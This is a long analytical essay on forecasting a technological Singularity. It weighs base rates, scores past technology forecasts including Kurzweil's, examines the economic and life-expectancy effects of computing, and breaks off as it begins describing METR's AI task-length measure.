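Even if we knew how often trends last, a forecast of a Singularity would also need a base rate for transformations of human life. Here the possible reference classes differ far more:

- **All technologies.** Most inventions change daily life very little, so the base rate for any particular one is close to zero. But there are a great many inventions, and this rate is little help in judging whether at least one of them will transform life.
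- **General-purpose technologies.** Economists use this term for technologies that change most of the economy, such as steam power, electricity and computers. If those are the only three in the past 250 years, the chance of at least one more in the next 75 is about 60%. However, US economic growth stayed near 2% a year while electricity and computers spread, so another such technology need not bring a Singularity.
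- **The shifts to farming and to industry.** Two such transitions in about 10,000 years imply a chance of roughly 1.5% in any 75 years, if every year counts equally.
- **Past claims that a transformation was near.** Henry Adams and Stine both belong here. If 50 such claims have all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 2% chance.

The last class measures how well people predict transformations, not how often transformations happen. The Industrial Revolution changed human life enormously, but it counts as a success in this class only if someone predicted it.

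Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how to forecast a transformation in a series of blog posts that began in 2008, and in person in 2011. Hanson's reference class was the rare transitions to faster growth. A commenter on a blog where Yudkowsky wrote preferred "beliefs in coming of a new world", which supposedly had a success rate of 0%. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls such disputes "reference class tennis". He accepts that base rates work well for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, because this year's shopping is as similar to past years' as those years are to one another. A Singularity has no such close precedents, so he thinks the choice of reference class largely determines the forecast.

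Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection and that he had also answered the detailed arguments. He sees base rates and detailed models as two ends of a continuum, and judges a forecast by how well grounded its concepts are.

The same forecaster can reach different conclusions from different reference classes. Hanson's growth transitions suggest another jump is possible fairly soon. But according to AI Impacts, he also thought the current AI boom looked much like earlier ones, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. AI has since far surpassed anything the earlier booms produced, so that comparison is now much less useful.

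### Davidson's combination of reference classes

A forecaster can use several classes instead of picking one, and see how far they agree. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year, this person learns only how much effort has gone into the research and that nobody has built AGI yet.

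After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

He therefore sets the chance of success in the first year, 1/N, from comparable cases. In his preferred version, every failed year adds one to the denominator, so the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of success within the first 75 years is then 75/(N + 74).

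| Davidson's reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance within 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50 | Between 2% and 60% |
| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 43% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 37% |
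| Proofs of notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | About 31% |

The 37% limit for transforming technologies and the 1.5% estimate from farming and industry both assume two past transformations. The limit is much higher mainly because Davidson assumes that a transformation is more likely in years with more technological progress, so an ordinary year in the 20th century counts for far more than a year in ancient times. Even forecasters who agree on the list of past cases can therefore reach very different base rates.

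Davidson settled on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, which gives about 4% by 2036. Measuring effort by the number of researchers raised this to 8%, and by computing power to 15%. His overall estimates, made before recent AI systems existed, were 8% by 2036 and 20% (range 5% to 35%) by 2100. He calls all the arguments behind these numbers fairly weak. For example, his list of ambitious technologies consists of successes, a selection bias he tried to correct for.

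His probabilities leave out most of the available information, so they are a starting point for people to update when they look at actual AI systems. An estimate of 8% means odds of 8 to 92. If someone then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, the odds become 80 to 92, a probability of 47%.

### Is an exceptional present too unlikely?

Some philosophers doubt that our time is special enough for such a change. Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries will be the most important. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is very unlikely. If humanity lasts a million years, then before we consider any evidence, each of the 10,000 centuries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. A forecast that the Singularity will happen within our lifetimes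 faces a similar objection.

Mogensen (2022) replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous, and criticizes both of MacAskill's arguments. Influence is also the wrong measure for technology forecasts, because life could change completely in a century when people had little control over the outcome.

We also know that our century's economy is growing fast. Karnofsky calculated that the economy can't keep growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, so at most about 82 future centuries can grow as fast as ours. If the most influential century has to be a fast-growing one, the starting chance that it is ours rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 80.

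Ordinary evidence can also outweigh a very low starting probability. In a lottery that draws six numbers out of 49, any particular result has a 1 in 14 million chance. Yet we believe the result when a newspaper prints it. If the paper misprints one draw in a hundred, the printed result is still 99% likely to be correct, because a mistake could have produced any of millions of other results.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is much weaker evidence about the distant future than about the near future, because it could look the same whether the trend had ten years left or a hundred.

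Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that its defenders make assumptions about growth without enough support, and that the leading philosophical defenses don't solve this problem. Bloom and colleagues measured falling research productivity, which gives his doubts some empirical backing.

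One reply is that a poorly supported assumption may still be true. Eth and Davidson have since tried to supply the missing evidence, though their estimate is disputed. Thorstad seems right that someone who predicts a sharp acceleration has to explain what would cause it. Astral Codex Ten places the burden of proof on people who predict a slowdown, but the two positions are compatible, since under both, anyone who expects the growth rate to change has to give a reason.

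Thorstad also disputes a narrower claim than the idea that technology will transform life within 75 years. Someone who agrees with him about self-improving AI could still expect computing power per dollar to keep doubling at its present pace, which may or may not be enough to transform human life.

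## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Nobody has a good base rate for how long trends last, but researchers can now check many old technology forecasts. Published accuracy scores for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the scoring rules.

### What the scoring studies found

The most famous list of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% received an average rating of at least "Okay", which meant a good prediction that had come true.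 Cheap worldwide communication and business use of computers were among the highest rated, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers whether they meant something weaker, but notes that they gave odds of up to five to one (83%) to some of the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list. They must therefore have been even more confident about the first 100.

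*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule, counting a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Just under 40% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule gives longer forecasts a wider window. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

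*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest accuracy, an average score of 0.76. It assesses 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020, taken from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a fully tested prototype, and could give partial credit. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) again puts the accuracy at 76% or better.

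Some of the assessment's scoring rules made a high score easier. It left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, and it counted prototypes even if no army had adopted them. But it also scored the forecasts two years before the target date, which made a high score harder, as did contradictions between some sources. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on land or in the air, so they couldn't both be right.

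Karnofsky (2022, *The track record of futurists seems fine*) commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for making correct predictions. Nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
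|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 | 33 | It happened by 2000, in the view of eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | 11 or more | It happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s | 20–30 | A tested prototype existed | 76% |
| Karnofsky | Predictions by three writers | Mostly 30 or more | Scorers judged it right | About half for Asimov and Clarke, 35% for Heinlein |

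Albright's judges could count a forecast as correct even if the innovation arrived decades before 2000, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as wrong because the innovation came too early. None of these studies tested forecasts made anywhere near 75 years ahead.

### Computing was easier to forecast

Accuracy varied widely by type of technology. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and vehicles.

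Albright thinks forecasts about computers and communications were more accurate because both fields were already on steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. Forecasters could extend those trends, but they had no similar trend to extend for human hibernation.

This is encouraging for trend extrapolation, but the two studies are not independent evidence. Both cover decades when Moore's law held, so they largely measure the success of the same trend. In other fields, the trends of the 1960s would have been a poor guide. The 1998 essay *The future is not what it used to be* considers someone who in 1966 had projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life. That person would have expected far more change than occurred. Electronics was the one large area where the same method would have predicted too little.

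Older forecasts did about as well as Kahn and Wiener's. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that less than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical expertise helped little, if at all. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This matters for the Singularity, which is a forecast about effects.

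### Vague wording, missing probabilities and famous successes

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined old forecasts and concluded that little can be learned from them. Many are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet qualifies, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Another forecast from the same year predicted "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be.

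A vague forecast can score well or badly depending on how generous the judge is. Precise forecasts avoid this problem and let us measure the size of an error. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, only 2% or 3% above the actual figure of about 6.2 billion. A simple count of right and wrong forecasts would miss how small that error was.

Most old forecasts also come without probabilities, so we can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. Someone who is right half the time was well calibrated if they gave each forecast a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

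We also need to know how hard the predictions were. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise in which forecasters said whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would occur within 30 years. They got 13 right, or 72%, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 5% of the time. Heinlein got credit for the easy prediction that nobody would invent time travel. He also made contradictory predictions about the common cold, saying in one place that researchers would still be looking for a cure and in another that they would have conquered it.

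People also remember striking successes and forget the rest. In 1964, Asimov described life 50 years later, and in 2014 the press widely praised his accuracy. Arb searched Asimov's nonfiction more broadly and found that only about half of his predictions were right, which is still respectable for forecasts that far ahead. Critics of forecasting can just as easily quote only famous failures. Even a complete list of someone's predictions leaves out whatever they failed to foresee, and Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious gap in their own study.

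Scoring many forecasts used to be slow. Arb's project took about eight weeks of work. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and score Asimov's predictions from one newspaper article. The model found ten of the 14 predictions that Arb had listed and gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. The test was tiny, and the model is now old, but AI could make it practical to score whole bodies of work instead of well-known passages, though it can't recover probabilities that forecasters never stated.

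### Kurzweil's record

Unlike most futurists, Kurzweil has published long lists of dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two of those dates have passed. He has scored his predictions for 2009 far higher than anyone else has.

| Who scored the predictions | Target year | Number of predictions | True or nearly true |
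|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 count | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | About 24% |

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports Kurzweil's first count and describes scoring him as "difficult and contentious". Kurzweil (2010) gives the second count in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, rating 115 predictions as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) recruited the nine volunteers who assessed the predictions for 2009, while Malo Bourgon organized the second group's assessment separately. A follow-up in 2020 covered the predictions for 2019.

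Much of the gap comes from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct partly because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the devices on a person's desk and noted that each new processor contained several "computers" (cores). Few readers in 1999 would have understood the predictions this way.

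The scorers also divided the text into predictions differently. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would be intelligent and that local roads would remain conventional. The volunteers scored these as two predictions, so he got credit for the second even though the first was wrong. Counted as one prediction, they would have been a single failure. Requiring every part to be right matters even more when a prediction has several parts. If each of three parts has an independent 70% chance of being right, there is only a 34% chance that all three are.

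Some of Kurzweil's complaints about his critics are fair. He said they tended to pick out a few failures and sometimes didn't know what was already on sale. Phone apps that translated speech became popular only at the end of 2009, so a reviewer could easily have missed them.

In 1999, Kurzweil forecast that a supercomputer would be capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. He called this essentially correct because IBM planned to have one running in 2012. His allowance for timing is fairly reasonable, since the rule that Fye and colleagues used would also let a 1999 forecast for 2009 come true as late as 2012. But a forecaster who gives a date should say in advance how late the forecast can come true and still count as correct.

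The volunteers' scores are probably a better guide to Kurzweil's accuracy than his own, because they had no stake in his reputation. Armstrong concludes that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at assessing himself. Karnofsky rates the record between "mediocre" and "fine", judging the forecasts too aggressive overall but with some notable successes.

Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over 20 years than over ten. All the volunteers who judged his predictions for 2019 agreed that five were false, including fully convincing artificial touch and phone calls that routinely projected three-dimensional images. His predictions about software were more accurate. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that speech recognition and automatic translation had caught up with Kurzweil's expectations, though only shortly before 2020, while his forecast of carbon nanotube chips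 had failed. His predictions about medicine were further off. He had expected life expectancy in the United States to be 100 or more in 2019, but it was about 79.

### The 2029 date

Kurzweil has kept the same date for human-level AI since 1999. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil wrote that his critics thought his date was off by decades or centuries, not just a few years.

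Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks much more plausible now than it did for most of that time, because AI systems can hold long conversations, write large programs and prove new theorems. The date could still be too early, especially by Kurzweil's own standard of a machine that can do everything a person can, including physical work. Automating physical work can take a long time. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that he had wrongly expected self-driving cars by 2009, and driverless taxis did not open to the general public until 2020.

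In 1999, Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029. If it arrived in 2033, he would have missed by only four years on a 30-year forecast. Under the 30% rule, which allows an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length, any date from 2020 to 2038 would count as a success. People who dismissed the forecast as centuries too early would have been much further off. One good date still wouldn't validate the rest of his timetable, since he made many forecasts by similar reasoning and a number of them failed. His forecast of a Singularity in 2045 also depends on what happens after AI reaches human level.

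### The Maes–Garreau law

Some critics attribute predicted dates like Kurzweil's to the forecaster's age. According to the Maes–Garreau law, people tend to predict that radical technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. The writer Kevin Kelly named the law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

In 1993, Maes listed colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every forecaster. This is an anecdote about a small group in one place, and the published accounts don't include her data.

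A fixed horizon could produce the same pattern. If most of her colleagues were around 50 and all of them expected the technology in about 20 years, their predicted dates would fall near their seventieth birthdays even if none of them had thought about death. To separate the two explanations, we need forecasts from people of different ages.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to test the law, which holds that the predicted dates fall near the end of each forecaster's expected life. Many dates were well before or after that point, so the data did not support the law. Experts and non-experts alike most commonly predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember to check the prediction when the date comes.

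Earlier forecasts of a coming transformation don't fit the law consistently either. Henry Adams would have been 83 in 1921, and Vinge was about 79 at the end of the 30 years he forecast. But von Foerster's doomsday fell on what would have been his 115th birthday, and Stine predicted endless life only for people born after 2000, which excluded him. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so he would probably need some of the life extension he predicts to see his Singularity.

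If forecasters' ages did bias their predictions, that would be a reason to give less weight to their judgment, but it wouldn't change data such as the number of transistors on a chip in 2021. Wishful thinking could still affect which machines a forecaster plots, how much computing power they think a brain needs, and how quickly they expect software to follow.

Other people can check those choices when the forecaster publishes the calculation. Even a large error in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity would barely move his dates, so bias there would make little difference, but his assumption about software leaves much more room for bias. When a date comes with no calculation, the forecaster's judgment is the only evidence for it, and a bias towards dates within their own lifetime would directly undermine that evidence.

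## Does exponential improvement change lives at the same rate?

A forecaster can correctly predict a technology's progress and still misjudge its effect on people's lives. Computing is a good test because, for about one human lifetime, it has improved far faster than anything else in everyday use.

### Two American lifetimes

The table compares an American lifetime that began in 1875 with one that began in 1950. The figures are approximate.

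| | 1875 to 1950 | 1950 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, after inflation | Rose just under fourfold | Rose just over fourfold |
| Life expectancy at birth | From the low 40s to 68 | From 68 to 79 |
| Crossing the country | From a week by train to 11 hours by air | From 11 hours to six |
| Homes | Most got running water, electric light and a refrigerator | Most got television, air conditioning and the internet |
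| Computing | From mechanical calculators to the first electronic computers | From a few room-sized machines to one in almost every pocket |

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the energy needed for one calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s electronic computer. Almost all of that improvement came in the second lifetime. Yet income grew at nearly the same rate in both lifetimes, and life expectancy rose less than half as much in the second as in the first.

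The economist Robert Gordon makes the fullest case that the earlier period changed life more. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that many of its improvements could happen only once. A family that stops carrying water from a well gains hours every week, but no later invention can free it from that work again. Gordon also estimates that total factor productivity, the part of output that more labor and capital can't explain, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only about 0.65% a year from 1970 to 2014, although computers spread through the economy in the second period.

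Kurzweil wrote that accelerating technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* compares this prediction with figures for 2002 to 2024 and finds no obvious increase in growth.

In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), noticed the same unevenness when he ordered Kurzweil's book. It took six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day, yet he could download many other books in minutes. He thought that people who work with computers overestimate the general pace of change, because progress outside their field had become very slow. That was a fair description of transport but too harsh on medicine, where drugs introduced in the 1990s had already turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one.

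### What output statistics miss

Critics of Gordon's comparison reply that output statistics undercount the gains from computing. Statisticians find it hard to value better quality, and a free search engine adds little to measured output. In a 2019 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported that the median American they surveyed would need about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don’t*, reports that the economist Michael Spence thinks the AI transformation could be the biggest in economic history and still barely show up in the statistics.

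The statistics also missed a lot in the first lifetime. Nobody's measured income rose because their children survived infancy. In 2012, Gordon asked audiences to imagine choosing between two bundles. One had running water, indoor toilets and the computers of 2002. The other had everything invented since then, but no running water or indoor toilets. He reported that people found the choice so obvious that they laughed. The comparison is biased because it sets ten years of electronics against one of the greatest improvements of the previous century, but it shows that old inventions can also be worth far more than people pay for them.

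Nordhaus looked for the missing growth in the industries that use computers. If statisticians underestimate how much a bank's computers have improved, the bank will seem to produce more from the same inputs. Hidden progress in computing should therefore appear as fast productivity growth in these industries. He found no broad increase of this kind up to 2014. His test narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it, because it can't detect gains that go straight to consumers, such as free maps.

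### Why a free input can change so little

Suppose a product costs $100 to make, including $5 for computing. If computing becomes free and the firm uses the same amount of it per product, the cost falls to $95. The firm can then make about 5.3% more products on the same budget (100/95 ≈ 1.053).

Most of this gain comes early. The first halving of the price of computing saves $2.50, the second saves $1.25, and after ten halvings the firm pays half a cent. If the price halves every two years, that takes 20 years. The other 55 years of a lifetime could bring another 27 halvings and save less than half a cent in total.

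However, people usually find new uses for something that gets cheaper. Quiggin's review focuses on how strongly they respond, which economists call the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, a fall in price increases use just enough to keep total spending on the product the same. In the table, computing starts at 5% of all spending, and its price falls 1,024-fold relative to everything else.

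| Elasticity | Computing used, relative to everything else | Computing's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 0.16% |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | 5% |
| 1.5 | About 33,000 times as much | 63% |

If the elasticity is well below 1, people do much the same things with computers at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy changes little. If it is well above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which then grows at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin pointed to communications, where he estimated that the rate of technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990, as messages became digital. He called steady growth a "knife-edge" because it requires an elasticity very close to 1.

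In 2005 he was not convinced that the Singularity was near, but he did not rule out unprecedented growth. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* and again in November, with new comments, as *The singularity and the knife-edge*. In the comments, he writes that the elasticity has stayed close to 1 for decades. Demand for AI is growing fast as AI gets cheaper, but he thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, though he says nobody can tell for sure.

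Slow complementary tasks are one reason demand may respond weakly. Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call these slow steps weak links. To estimate how much weak links have mattered in the past, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider a scenario in which machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over any new tasks. American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, or 57% under a more cautious assumption. These figures are rough, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines performed in each decade. If they are roughly right, most of the productivity growth came from giving machines new tasks rather than from making them better at the tasks they already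 did.

### Nordhaus's tests for a Singularity

Nordhaus turned this reasoning into a set of tests. He treats economic growth of more than 20% a year as a Singularity and asks whether US data show the economy heading that way.

His demand-side test is whether consumers shift their spending towards whatever is getting cheaper fastest. In data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, they shifted slightly away from it, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1% a year. Information technology was an exception, since its share of spending rose as its prices fell. Even a strong shift could only raise growth towards the rate of the fastest sector.

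Runaway growth has to come from the supply side. If firms can easily replace workers with computers and software, which Nordhaus calls information capital, that capital helps to produce more of itself. In his simulation, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise extremely fast, although workers receive a shrinking share of total income.

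The table shows his supply-side results, which mostly use data up to about 2014, beside ratings from July 2026. The ratings come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which uses three of his six tests and adds others.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | Nordhaus's result | Date if the trend continues | Stanford rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous | None | Dropped |
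| Productivity growth is rising | Failed | None | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Failed | None | Dropped |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed | More than a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity is rising unmeasured outside computing | Failed | None | Dropped |

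Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. His dates are weaker evidence than his failed tests, because he got them by extending slow trends in a straight line. In his own simulation, growth stays slow for decades and then takes off, so extending the slow phase that way would put the takeoff too late. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, also objects that the paper uses a fairly small amount of data from a short period.

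The Stanford lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Of the 12 indicators it tracks, it rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The lab compares each indicator with what would be normal if its trend had gone flat in 2010, so an old trend that simply kept rising can earn a high rating. Both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were rising long before modern AI.

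More recent productivity figures are better. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. One good year is little evidence of a new trend, and his lab still rated labor productivity growth as neutral in July. Over a 75-year lifetime, though, growth of 1.4% a year would raise output per hour 2.8-fold, while 2.7% would raise it 7.4-fold.

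### Life expectancy

The most important forecast for a single person is how long they will live. Kurzweil's predicted dates for life extension depend on medicine adding at least one year to life expectancy for every year that passes.

The best-known long trend in this field is linear. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel tracked the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since 1840. It rose steadily by about three months a year, from 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Experts had repeatedly predicted a maximum, and on average some country exceeded it five years after the prediction was published.

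Exponential progress in medicine can produce linear growth in life expectancy. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age therefore gives a 68-year-old the risk that a 60-year-old had before, and adds about eight years to life expectancy. If the risk keeps halving at regular intervals, life expectancy rises by the same amount each time.

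For life expectancy to rise by a year every year, people's risk of death would have to halve about every eight years. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate took about 75 years to halve after 1950. Earlier generations could also raise life expectancy by saving children. Around 1880, roughly one American baby in five died before its first birthday. By 1950 it was about one in 34, so ending infant deaths could have added only about two more years to life expectancy.

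S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, they argue that the rise in life expectancy has slowed overall, and they think it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men will reach 100.

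| | Gain per calendar year | Gain if it lasted 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Record for women, 1840–2000 | 3 months | 18 years |
| Japanese women, 2000–2024 | Just over 1 month | 8 years |
| What Kurzweil's claim needs | At least 12 months | At least 75 years |

The newer data support Olshansky. If record life expectancy had kept rising at its old pace after 2000, it would have passed 90 by 2024, but Japanese women's life expectancy was only about 87. Life expectancy has repeatedly passed its predicted limits, which is a good reason to distrust any exact limit, but even at its old pace the record rose only a quarter as fast as Kurzweil's forecast requires.

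Life expectancy at birth also overstates the progress available to people who are already old. An American aged 65 can now expect to live almost 20 more years, and one aged 70 about 16, so a person of that age loses about nine months of remaining life expectancy each year. Medicine would have to add nine months a year at those ages to offset that loss, but since 1950 it has added less than one month a year.

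Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for treatments that markedly slow aging itself, which is roughly what Kurzweil predicts. Past trends can't rule such treatments out, because no earlier advance worked that way. AI may find candidate drugs much faster than people do, but another weak link is the years of watching patients it takes to show that a drug lengthens human life.

### If machines took over most tasks at once

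All of this evidence comes from technologies that took over some tasks and left the rest to people. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view that superintelligent AI would instead transform the world very soon after it surpassed people at nearly everything. If machines did almost all tasks, few bottlenecks would remain.

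Jones and Tonetti have a formula that helps to test this reply. Suppose that tasks making up a share s of all costs become free, and let σ measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Output is then multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They use σ = 0.3, which means tasks are poor substitutes. Making all cognitive work free, which they put at a third of the economy, would then raise output by less than a fifth. However, the formula leaves the remaining tasks unchanged, as if everyone whose work became free did nothing. If those workers and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would be higher by another factor of 1/(1 − s).

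| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% higher | 8% higher |
| One third | 19% higher | 79% higher |
| 95% | 3.6 times as high | 72 times as high |

The reply is therefore correct in principle. Automating a third of the economy produces a large one-time gain, while automating 95% could produce something like a Singularity. A 72-fold rise over 15 years would mean growth of 33% a year.

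The disagreement is mostly about how soon the last tasks will be automated. When Jones and Tonetti extend the historical pace of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that even this scenario is too slow. The scenario has growth of 13% a year in 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point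 to growth.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but doubt that economic growth will follow so quickly. They list the conditions that would all have to hold for that to happen. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, including research, and people would have to keep spending on automated goods rather than on scarce materials or human company. Firms would also need customers and a reason to invest, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little economic damage. Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

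Their doubts seem reasonable for the next decade, since much physical and personal work still depends on people. The doubts apply less to a whole lifetime, and Moll and Imas say they are not discussing 2080 or 2100. Their preferred baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is already growth of 4% to 5% a year. If growth of 4.7% lasted 75 years, people would be about 31 times as rich, compared with 4.4 times at the historical 2%.

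## What does the growth in AI task length show?

Moll and Imas's doubts about rapid economic growth depend on how soon AI takes over the work that people still do. The best-known relevant trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2023.

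### How METR measures task length

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.
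2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results that shows how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's task length is the point where that chance is 50%.

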